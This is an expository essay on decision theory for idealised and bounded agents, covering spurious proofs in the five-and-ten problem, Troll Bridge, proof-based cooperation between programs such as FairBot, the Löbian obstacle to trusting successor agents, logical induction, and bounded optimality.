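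Searching longer for proofs leads the agent to a worse choice. An agent with a very short search doesn't find the proof and takes the ten by default, while an agent with a long enough search always takes the five. Experience doesn't correct the mistake either, because the agent never takes the ten and so never sees what happens when it does.

The example depends partly on the ten being the default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and then takes the better action. It takes the ten here, because the correct proof is very short. But a spurious proof doesn't get much longer when the world is harder to predict. Replacing U with a more complicated program that always gives the same results may therefore make the spurious proof the shortest one.

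People don't have this problem. Someone who is sure to take the ten may struggle to imagine taking the five, and may think "I'd have to be blind". Unlike the program's absurd prediction, which is about the better option, this one is about the worse option and so does no harm.

### Uncertainty, exploration and the chicken rule

Spurious proofs depend on the agent being able to prove what it will do, so several proposed repairs try to keep it from knowing. Demski and Garrabrant argue that being unsure whether its hardware will fail does not protect the agent, because an agent that is 95% sure of being in a five-and-ten problem can make the usual mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty may also give the agent the wrong counterfactuals. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to turn out badly because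 it would be malfunctioning, and it may go left for that reason without learning which path is better.

Another repair is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, at moments it can't predict. If it plays similar games often enough, it learns what each action leads to. But it learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and may regard it as an anomaly. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant that concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile and made a habit of it.

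Under the "chicken rule," an agent that proves it won't take some action immediately takes that action. A proof that the agent won't take the ten would therefore make it take the ten, so the proof's conclusion would be false. A sound formal system proves nothing false, so it contains no such proof, and the agent can no longer reject the ten because it has proved it won't take it.

Later versions drop the chicken rule by changing what the agent looks for. They give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of P stops only if a proof exists, so the agent can use the oracle to find out whether P is provable without an arbitrary time limit. The tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* rewrites such agents as formulas of provability logic, which treats "it is provable that" as a basic operator.

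One such agent considers outcomes from best to worst. In the five-and-ten problem, it first checks whether taking the five provably yields 10. If it did, the agent would take the five and get 5, making the theorem false, so a sound system can't prove it. The agent then checks whether taking the ten provably yields 10. This follows directly from the code of U, so the agent takes the ten. Acting on an over-optimistic proof would make its conclusion false, whereas the original program responded to a spurious proof about the ten by avoiding the ten, which made the proof's conclusion true.

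This agent takes an action whenever its formal system proves that the action is best. One researcher thought it "cheating" to give the agent an oracle whose answers that system can't work out. But the result also holds for ordinary programs that search proofs of limited length, because a version of Löb's theorem covers such proofs. The agent's real limitation is that it acts only on what it can prove and cannot weigh risks.

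### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski has drawn attention to a problem called Troll Bridge and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying off it. If the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge with the agent on it, and the agent gets −10. In the first version, the reason counts as dumb if the agent's formal system, Peano arithmetic, is inconsistent.

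Suppose an agent takes the action with the highest provable utility. If it crosses the bridge even though it can prove that crossing yields −10, it must also have proved that crossing yields something better. Its system has then proved two different values for the same act, so the system is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10. The agent can prove all of this, so it can prove that if "crossing yields −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent proves that crossing yields −10, so it does not cross.

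Staying off the bridge is defensible for this agent, since it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. Its reasoning is harder to defend, because the agent is certain that crossing would lead to disaster when it should only consider that possible. One might expect a probabilistic agent to weigh the risk and cross.

The second version shows that it doesn't. This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, and normally takes the action with the higher expected utility. The exception is a chicken rule, under which it crosses if it assigns crossing probability 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. The expected utility of crossing is then −10, which is worse than 0, so the agent could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would destroy the bridge. Once again, if the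 claim is provable it is true, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, and the agent refuses to cross. The same argument applies however small the loss from the explosion is. Even if it were only 0.000001, the agent would still give up the 10 it could get by crossing.

Random exploration also fails if the troll counts it as a dumb reason. According to Demski, an exploring agent that learns to reason about unproved statements may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, before it finds the proof and stops crossing.

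A critic points out that an agent with limited computing power might never find the proof. Demski answers that the argument only requires the agent to accept the proofs it sees and to see this one eventually. An agent could also protect itself by letting its beliefs follow logic only loosely. He finds this unprincipled, because following logic more closely would then improve the agent's beliefs but make its decisions much worse.

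Other readers find the refusal reasonable, given that the agent can't rule out its own inconsistency. Demski replies that a chess player has to work out what a move would lead to without first assuming that only an insane player would make it. Otherwise she will reject good moves merely because she isn't going to play them. He compares the agent to the evidential decision theorist who refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. Crossing would be a sign that something was wrong with the agent's reasoning, and the agent treats this as a reason not to cross.

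Demski seems to be right about the probabilistic version, where the agent turns down a large gain to avoid a negligible loss. He doesn't think such trolls are common. But the chicken rule was meant to block spurious proofs, and in Troll Bridge that same rule allows a new one. Dropping the rule would bring back the five-and-ten problem, a much more ordinary situation.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

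Löb's theorem can also help agents. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player is a program that can read the other's source code before it moves. The programs play once, and each gets 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither side would gain by submitting a different program.

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies form a program equilibrium and get 2 each. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect. Simulating the opponent doesn't solve this, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

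*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If FairBot's formal system is sound, no opponent can exploit it, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against another FairBot, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". The programs' definitions imply that □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both programs cooperate and "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable, and they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found this result first. The outcome is cooperation because FairBot defects unless it finds a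 proof that the other program cooperates. By the same argument, two programs that defected only on finding a proof that the other defects would both defect.

The two FairBots don't need to share code. They can use different programming languages, and even different formal systems, as long as both systems include a common core that can carry out the argument. They also form an equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that defects loses the other's cooperation and gets 1 instead of 2. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* deals with a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length k. Critch proved that two of these cooperate if k is large enough, rather than reaching the limit without finding a proof and defecting.

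FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, and give the deliberately silly example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital but almost certainly won't, so in the game's terms it counts as cooperating with her. Nobody thinks this obliges her to help it spread by going out and infecting her friends.

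Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, while FairBot and another PrudentBot pass both. For the second test, PrudentBot has to assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it can't find a proof that DefectBot will cooperate, but if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, such a proof would exist, because an inconsistent system proves every statement.

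PrudentBot has to check how its opponent acts toward a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program of this type checks only how its opponent will act toward it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. In both matches the opponent provably cooperates, so this check can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

PrudentBot isn't the best possible program, and under many natural definitions of "best" no program could be. For any program X, some opponent cooperates with everyone except X. TrollBot cooperates with others only if it can prove that they would cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards programs that can be exploited. Barasz and colleagues doubt that anyone would meet TrollBot in practice, but they haven't turned that doubt into a formal standard of success. The approach also leaves bargaining unsolved, because it doesn't settle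 which outcome programs should aim for in games with several good ones.

The result requires each player to see the code that the other will actually run. It also assumes that the proofs are reliable and that both players have time to find them, though the search might take intractably long. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which uses FairBot as a worked example, likewise assumes that the formal system is sound. Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They think their theorems show only that a better decision theory is possible.

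Even so, this is progress toward agents that reason consistently about others who predict them. Unlike an FDT agent, FairBot doesn't need anyone to specify which other programs run the same function it does. It works out from the code whether the other program will cooperate, without evaluating what would happen if its own output were different.

### The Löbian obstacle to trust

An agent that can build or modify other agents faces a similar problem over time. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff introduced "tiling" agents, which approve building successors much like themselves, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Such an agent takes an action b only if its system S proves that b will achieve the goal.

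Suppose such an agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't predict what the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will take an action only if S proves that the action achieves the goal. To approve the successor, the agent must get from "S proves that b achieves the goal" to "b achieves the goal" for every b the successor might choose. By Löb's theorem, S can prove that step only for actions it can already prove will achieve the goal. If S could prove it for every action, it would also prove that blowing up the laboratory achieves the goal. The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as well as it does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

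The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker system. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable, so an agent at level 10 can build one at level 9, which can build one at level 8. Each generation can prove less than the last, and after ten steps the last agent cannot build a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles. Their extension to agents that maximise expected utility was very crude.

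Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares proved that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors if they can prove that their environment has some convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014) showed that causal graphs with a particular structure meet this condition, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment may have no proof that its environment has these properties.

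The essay *Escaping the Loebian Obstacle* proposes that agents hold some beliefs about their logic from outside it. Anyone who relies on a logic must already believe that what it proves is true, even though the logic can't prove this, and can extend that belief to proofs that another agent finds. A critic replied that the agent would then understand only successors that use the bare logic. If a successor also relies on beliefs about the logic, the agent needs a further belief about those beliefs, and the same obstacle arises one level up. This objection seems decisive against the proposal as a general solution, although the proposal might work for an agent that only has to check other agents' proofs in the bare logic.

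Too much trust also causes problems. In the procrastination paradox, an agent's only goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. Each day it can press the button or leave it to the next day's version of itself, but it may leave it only if it can prove that someone will eventually press it. Suppose it trusts all the next version's proofs. It reasons that tomorrow's version will do only what provably leads to a press, so the button will be pressed even if it doesn't press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Agents with a limited number of levels avoid this problem because the version at the bottom trusts no successor and has to press the button itself.

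### Updateless agents that approve of themselves

The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that demand proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successors. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to prove such a result for updateless decision theory. They define one version of an agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They want to know when an artificial agent would leave its own safeguards in place, but they also treat self-trust as a condition of rationality in general.

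Their first theorem concerns UDT1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that a policy's results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, so a robot that rewires itself with a soldering iron to make itself do something tomorrow does no better than one that pretends to use the iron and does the same thing tomorrow anyway. For every policy that includes self-modification, another does equally well without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

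Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a UDT1.1 agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so no version of it ever has to trust another. They want a result in which the agent can't predict what its later self will do and relies instead on knowing how that self decides. UDT1.0, which chooses a response only to the situation it is in, comes closer to this.

UDT1.0's trouble coordinating copies can also make an agent settle for a worse outcome because it expects its other self to do so. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and is told the second time that this is the second choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self has an 80% chance of pressing red, then red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 and green is worth 0.2 ×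 $10 = $2, so it presses red. An agent that foresaw this would have a reason to rewrite itself, so any theorem about UDT1.0 has to exclude such cases.

The main theorem shows that an agent gains nothing by using its present action to force its later self to do b in some other situation. By a fairness assumption, forcing b is worth the same as pretending to force it when the later self does b anyway. That can't be worth more than the best combination of a present action and a later one, and the agent expects its later self to choose its part of the best combination without being forced. The agent doesn't need to know what its later self will do, only that it will follow UDT1.0.

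The third step depends on a strong assumption that Demski and colleagues call "faith in joint argmax". The agent must expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option, even though it doesn't know which option that is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They also assume that each modification changes the response to only one situation and can't trigger further modifications. They suspect that a learning agent can't avoid some limit of this kind, because it can never finish observing the consequences of a permanent change.

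The theorem answers the question of self-trust better than the work on proof-based agents did, but it assumes much of what we would like to explain. An agent with limited computing power has no guarantee that its later self will find the best move, or that its own estimate of that move's value is right.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens that assumption. If the agent's estimate of what its later self will achieve is too low by at most ε, the agent never prefers a self-modification by more than ε, because the rest of the proof doesn't increase the error. If the agent learns by testing which actions deliver the rewards it was led to expect, its average error shrinks to zero over time.

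The basic version of this result assumes that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another. Suppose that option 1 is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does in another situation, and option 2 is worth 0.8 or 0.1. Option 1 is better in both cases. But if the bad case accompanies option 1 and the good case accompanies option 2, the agent estimates their values at 0.2 and 0.8 and takes option 2. These numbers have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, so the assumption rules out the kind of correlation that updateless decision theory was meant to handle. The assumption is unnecessary if the agent accepts a weaker form of optimality or commits to exploring, but exploration has the drawbacks that the security guard example illustrates.

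An average error of zero is also a weak guarantee against self-modification. The agent may still prefer to change itself on rare occasions, and one permanent change may be enough to produce a different agent.

In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes Eisenstat's earlier, more limited tiling result for agents that assign probabilities to unproved statements. One reader asks whether a complete solution is necessary, or whether a system could keep one part of its learning algorithm fixed and improve only the rest. A designer who can enforce that restriction would avoid some of the difficulty, but the restriction wouldn't explain what makes self-trust rational for an agent that is free to change everything.

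### What an agent can do without a proof

Proof-based agents can have goals about the world, since their utility is the output of a program that describes the world, and that utility need not depend on what they observe. But someone has to give them that program. Agents like the one in the five-and-ten problem know the complete source code from the start and have nothing to learn. These agents can meet the standard of taking the provably best action, but that standard gives no guidance when no action is provably best.

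These agents can work with limited computing power only in the sense that they can stop searching for proofs after a fixed time. If a search ends without a proof, the agent falls back on a default action, no matter how likely the statement it was testing was to be true. To do better, it would need degrees of confidence in statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

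## Logical induction and beliefs about unproved statements

Mathematicians often have some degree of confidence in statements that no one has proved. A partial result can make them surer of a conjecture without proving it, as when Yitang Zhang's bound on the gaps between primes seemed to support the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it assumes logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that gives every sentence of a formal language a probability and revises these probabilities daily, while a theorem prover slowly works out what follows from some axioms. The only requirement is that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited money from the reasoner at limited risk.

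### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

The reasoner's probabilities serve as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at the price it posts.

Suppose a reasoner prices both a sentence and its negation at $0.60. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader will owe $1 and keep $0.20, without needing to know what the sentence is about. If the prices never change, the trader can repeat this every day and will be $100 ahead after 500 days. If both prices are $0.40, the trader can buy both shares for $0.80, and together they are worth $1. To avoid such losses, the reasoner must bring the sum of the two prices to $1. Whether they should end up at $0.50 and $0.50 or at $0.90 and $0.10 depends on what other traders know about the subject.

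The formal criterion makes "unlimited money at limited risk" precise. By day n, the theorem prover has produced a finite list of sentences, such as everything Peano arithmetic proves in at most n characters. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on the list true. A trader is a program that issues a set of buy and sell orders T_n on each day n, and it is efficient if its running time is at most polynomial in n. W(T_1 + … + T_n) is the value, in world W, of all the cash and shares the trader has accumulated by day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

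A trader can profit from shares that never pay out, because its wealth is judged by plausible worlds. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but settle neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30, for $5 in all. Once the prover has proved "A or B", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

Unlike a ban on every sure-loss bet, this criterion is weak enough for a limited reasoner to meet, but it also allows some days of bad prices. A logical inductor with all its prices changed to zero on day 23 is still a logical inductor, since no trader can make an unlimited profit from a finite number of bad days.

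### How to find the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. They first list all the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. If a program hasn't produced valid orders when its time runs out, it makes no trade that day.

The algorithm then gives each trader a budget. If a trader's budget is b dollars, the algorithm scales down its orders so that it can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. The algorithm merges all the traders, at every whole-dollar budget, into a single firm, in which the k-th trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). For example, the third trader with a budget of $4 has a weight of 1/128. The firm can lose at most $2. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm could too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited.

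The remaining step is to find prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Suppose only one sentence is on sale, at price p, and the firm has two members. One buys 3 × (0.8 − p) shares and the other buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 0.7, the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3, so the firm's net trade is zero.

When there are many sentences, the argument uses a rule that raises the price of whatever the firm would buy and lowers the price of whatever it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. If the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm searches for prices close enough to these that the firm gains at most 2^(−n)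 dollars on day n. The firm's total gain is then less than $1, so neither it nor any single trader exploits the market.

The proof fails without continuity. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below $0.50". If a trader could buy at any price below $0.50 and sell at any other, no price would stop it from trading. A trader whose trades vary continuously with the price must do neither at some price.

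### What a logical inductor learns

Many properties follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could exploit any market that lacked them. The simplest is that, for every sentence φ, the price P_n(φ) converges to a limit as n grows. If the price kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices also obey the laws of probability. They are 1 for theorems, 0 for refutable sentences, and strictly between 0 and 1 for sentences that the axioms leave open.

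Convergence alone is not impressive, because a reasoner could achieve it for theorems by waiting for each proof. A logical inductor also learns patterns ahead of the proofs. If φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … is a series of theorems that an efficient program can write down, then

P_n(φ_n) → 1 as n → ∞,

however long the proofs are. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. For each input n, they do prove that the output is 0, 1 or 2, because one can run the program and see. If the runs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on, the tenth takes a billion days. From some day onwards, the inductor will nevertheless be nearly certain of the n-th statement by day n. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will also add up to nearly 1, even while the inductor has no idea which is true.

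Calibration concerns sentences without such a pattern. Take an efficiently computable series of sentences, each of which the axioms prove or refute, and select the nth sentence if its price on day n is between, say, 0.79 and 0.81. If infinitely many sentences are selected and the proportion of them that are true converges, its limit is within that range. (The exact theorem blurs the edges of the range slightly.) This can fail if the proportion doesn't converge. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each block has its own remote digit of pi, with all its sentences true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. A price of 0.5 is right for each sentence, but after a block of a billion true sentences, far more than half of the sentences so far are true.

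A related theorem resolves Savage's puzzle about betting on pi. If no efficient method predicts certain remote digits better than chance, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1.

The inductor also forms beliefs about its own later beliefs. If f(n) is a later day, and E_n is the expected value according to the prices on day n, then under mild conditions on f,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n[P_{f(n)}(φ_n)] → 0.

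A logical inductor does not keep expecting its probability for a sentence to rise or fall. Roughly, on the supposition that it will later give a sentence a probability above 0.95, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 0.95. The exceptions are sentences that refer to the later probability itself, and the theorem has a form that allows for them.

Löb's theorem rules out this kind of self-trust for agents that rely on proof. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic also comes to trust arithmetic by induction. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns to arithmetic having no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer tends to 1 as n grows, but the probability it assigns to arithmetic being consistent, with no limit on proof length, stays below 1.

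Convergence and the laws of probability hold only in the limit. The other results apply to finite days, but they guarantee good behaviour only from some unknown day onwards, and a reasoner may assign absurd probabilities for a trillion days before then. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this can't be fixed. If a program could compute how long to wait before a theorem's price exceeds any given level below 1, it could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by waiting that long and checking the price, and no program can decide that for arithmetic.

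### Prices for actions that the agent never takes

The obvious way to make an agent out of a logical inductor is to have it take the action with the highest expected utility, given that it takes the action. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) tries this on the five-and-ten problem. The agent's utility U_n is 0.5 if its action A_n is to take the five and 1 if it takes the ten. It takes the five if

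E_n(U_n | A_n = 5) > E_n(U_n | A_n = 10),

and otherwise takes the ten. One would expect it to learn to take the ten, but with some logical inductors it doesn't.

The problem arises because traders neither gain nor lose on bets about the utility of an action the agent doesn't take. Suppose the market's expected utility for taking the ten is only 0.2. A trader can bet that this is too low by buying one share in "the agent takes the ten and gets utility 1" and selling 0.2 shares in "the agent takes the ten". At the market's prices, the purchase and the sale cancel out. If the agent took the ten, the trader would gain $0.80. But 0.2 is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the five, all these shares are worthless, and the trader gains nothing. A wealthy trader that bet the other way loses nothing and can hold the price down again the next day.

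The theorems don't prevent this, because they make the differences between prices shrink but do little to constrain the ratios. If "takes the ten" costs $0.001 and "takes the ten and gets utility 1" costs $0.0002, the two prices are almost equal, as they should be, but the agent acts on their ratio, which is still 0.2.

Forced exploration would make these bets pay out. Suppose the agent takes the ten whenever it assigns a probability below 0.01 to doing so. As long as it would otherwise take the five, "the agent takes the ten" is true exactly when its price is below $0.01. This resembles the self-referential sentence above, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of such a sentence approaches its threshold. So the agent would take the ten about one day in a hundred, and traders that bet against the ten would run out of money.

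Exploration can teach the agent the wrong lesson, however, as in the security guard example. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might normally take both boxes and face a predictor that can't foresee the days on which it explores. The predictor then predicts two-boxing every day and always leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000 on ordinary days and $0 on days when it explores by taking only the opaque box. Its experience therefore favours two-boxing, although an agent that reliably took one box would get $1,000,000.

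A commenter on Garrabrant's post observes that agents with a halting oracle handle the five-and-ten problem without any such device, and suggests that the obstacle comes from approximating the ideal agent rather than from the ideal itself. That seems right for agents that know the exact code of their world, but it is little help to an embedded agent, which can only ever approximate the ideal.

Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* sketches a scheme in which an agent looks at what other agents in a series did and what various traders predicted. This pools the agents' experience, but predictions about an action that none of them takes still can't be checked against a result.

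Another response is to accept that expectations conditional on an action are the right ones. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* supports this with a betting argument. Suppose that an agent's expected utility conditional on some action is 0.5, but that it thinks the action would bring about 0.8. Before the agent acts, a bookmaker pays it 0.5 for a ticket that pays out the utility of the action, with a refund if the agent does something else. If the agent takes the action, the bookmaker sells the ticket back for 0.79, so the agent loses 0.29. If it doesn't, it gains nothing. This is a good reason for the two expectations to agree about actions the agent sometimes takes. If the agent never takes the action, every bet ends in a refund, so the argument can't fill the gap that Garrabrant found. The essay also treats Troll Bridge as a real difficulty for the view, and looks for a solution in which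 the two kinds of expectation are equal in value but remain different concepts.

Similar questions come up in pure mathematics. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unusual kind. The theorem was proved in 1994, so in strict logic any conclusion now follows from assuming that it is false. Garrabrant and colleagues think that a logical inductor probably has sensible conditional beliefs before a proof is found, but they have not proved this.

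### Choosing by early beliefs

Garrabrant's other obstacle is that an agent using a logical inductor has no way to be updateless about computations. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $100, and if it is even, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. Paying is still the better policy for someone who hasn't computed the digit, so an updateless agent should pay even after computing that it is odd.

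To follow this advice, an agent with a logical inductor would have to choose its policy using the prices from some earlier day. But an early inductor is ignorant in a different way from a Bayesian with a broad prior. The Bayesian's prior covers every observation she might make and what she would conclude from it, and learning only removes possibilities. The inductor on day 5 has taken only five traders into account and assigns a price of zero to all but finitely many sentences. It may give "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" probabilities of 0.7 each. Its probabilities for "Omega predicts well" and "$10,000 is more than $100" may also be unreasonable.

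Choosing a later day helps only if the agent comes to understand Omega's forecast before it works out the digit. Suppose instead that the inductor works out the digit by day 20 but doesn't understand until day 1,000 that the forecast depends on the agent's policy. Before day 20 the agent can't see why it should pay, and by day 1,000 it already knows the digit, so it knows that paying brings nothing. On no day does it have both the uncertainty about the digit and the understanding of the forecast that the updateless argument needs.

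The inductor's trust in its later beliefs doesn't solve the problem, because it gives the early inductor a reason to leave the decision to later prices. An agent that acts on later prices is updating, and will keep the $100.

The 2025 theorem on self-trust by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport does not resolve the conflict, because its assumption of "faith in joint argmax" is not guaranteed to hold for the prices on an early day.

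### Radical probabilism

Demski draws a broader lesson from logical induction and connects it with Richard Jeffrey's radical probabilism. On the usual Bayesian view, a rational agent changes its probabilities only by becoming certain of some proposition and conditioning on it. Radical probabilists also allow other changes. For example, someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion, without being able to name anything she has learned. Her change of mind can be rational as long as it wasn't predictable and nobody could exploit it.

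Logical inductors fit this description well, since their prices move as traders gain and lose money. Because prices can move so freely, we can explain little about any particular change with the theory. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant and colleagues concede that their inductor's update mechanism is not very transparent, and they leave open the possibility of a more principled account.

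Radical probabilism, the view that beliefs can change rationally without an observation, explains why updatelessness and logical induction clash. An updateless agent needs a fixed prior and a list of possible observations to choose a policy. If radical probabilism is right, the agent may have no such list. This explanation doesn't resolve the clash, and one could equally conclude that updatelessness was a mistake or that logical induction is the wrong theory of belief.

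One critic asks why an agent should care about being exploitable by traders that don't exist in its environment. The critic holds that good beliefs are those that lead to good results, and that a theory should derive its standards for belief from that. Demski accepts that this is a weakness, but thinks the many attractive properties that follow from the betting criterion count strongly in its favour. The critic's point seems especially serious for a theory of agents, because an agent can satisfy the betting criterion perfectly and still fail the five-and-ten problem, getting only half the utility available.

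Demski also argues informally that an agent built on a logical inductor would escape the procrastination paradox. If the agent never pressed the button, "Nobody ever presses the button" would be consistent with sound axioms, so its probability would stay above some positive number, and the probability of an eventual press if the agent waits would stay below 1. The probability of a press if the agent presses today should be almost 1, so sooner or later pressing would look better. This last step is weak because an agent that never presses the button has no guarantee that its beliefs about pressing are correct, for the same reason that the other agent never learned the value of the ten.

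### What the inductor doesn't think about

In the limit, a logical inductor predicts at least as well as the universal prior behind AIXI, in the sense that, for some positive constant C, it gives every string of bits at least C times the probability that the universal prior gives. Unlike AIXI, it is computable. It also doesn't need a single hypothesis that describes the whole world, because each trader can contribute one regularity and ignore everything else. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that some of the sentences could be about the bits of a webcam image, so that one market would learn about both mathematics and the physical world.

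A logical inductor cannot direct its own computation. Someone interested in Goldbach's conjecture can't instruct it to spend its time on related sentences, and it never assesses whether a better answer would justify further calculation.

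## Rational choice with limited computation

An agent that tries to weigh the value of a better answer against the effort of working it out faces a regress. Deciding how long to think about a problem takes thought, so the agent must also decide how long to think about that, and so on. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin observes that people stop at some point in daily life and asks what would make it rational to stop there.

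*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* reviews two kinds of reply. Some theorists weaken the demands of rationality, as Herbert Simon did with his idea of satisficing. Others judge an act by the thinking that led to it. Theorists of bounded optimality do something similar, but they judge the whole program that does the thinking.

### Settling for good enough

Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted a standard of choice suited to the information and computing power that real organisms have. An agent that satisfices sets an aspiration level in advance, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that meets that level. Someone selling a car might accept the first offer of at least $8,000, without waiting to compare it with later ones.

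The rule is easy to follow, but someone has to choose the level. If offers are spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, and waiting for another one costs the seller $200, the best level is $8,000. The next offer has a 20% chance of beating $8,000, by an average of $1,000, so waiting for it would gain her $200 on average and cost her $200. To work this out, she has to know how the offers are spread and do some algebra, and she then has to decide whether the algebra is worth her time. If she picks a level without calculating, the regress stops, but the level may be bad.

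Economists often assume that a limited agent uses the best available procedure for making choices, which seems to contradict the assumption that it is limited. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, removes the contradiction by continuing the regress of deciding how to decide past every finite level. The result is a model of how the agent perceives all its options, including every way of refining its perceptions, and in that model the agent surely takes the option it perceives as best. This justifies the economists' assumption but does little to help an agent decide when to stop thinking.

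### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian proposed asking which program an agent should run, instead of which act it should choose. They objected to two of the usual standards in artificial intelligence. The first requires only that a program eventually return the right choice, but such a program may be useless. In chess, it could take 10^50 times too long. The second, suggested by the statistician I. J. Good, is to maximise expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. A chess program that did this for each move would examine only the lines of play that lead it to the best move it can find in time, but identifying those lines may be harder than choosing the move.

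Their own definition starts with a machine M, the set L_M of all programs that M can run, and a probability p(E) for each environment E in which the agent may have to act. The value of a program l is

V(l) = Σ_E p(E) × U(l, M, E),

where U(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when M runs l in E. A program l* is bounded-optimal if V(l*) ≥ V(l) for every l in L_M.

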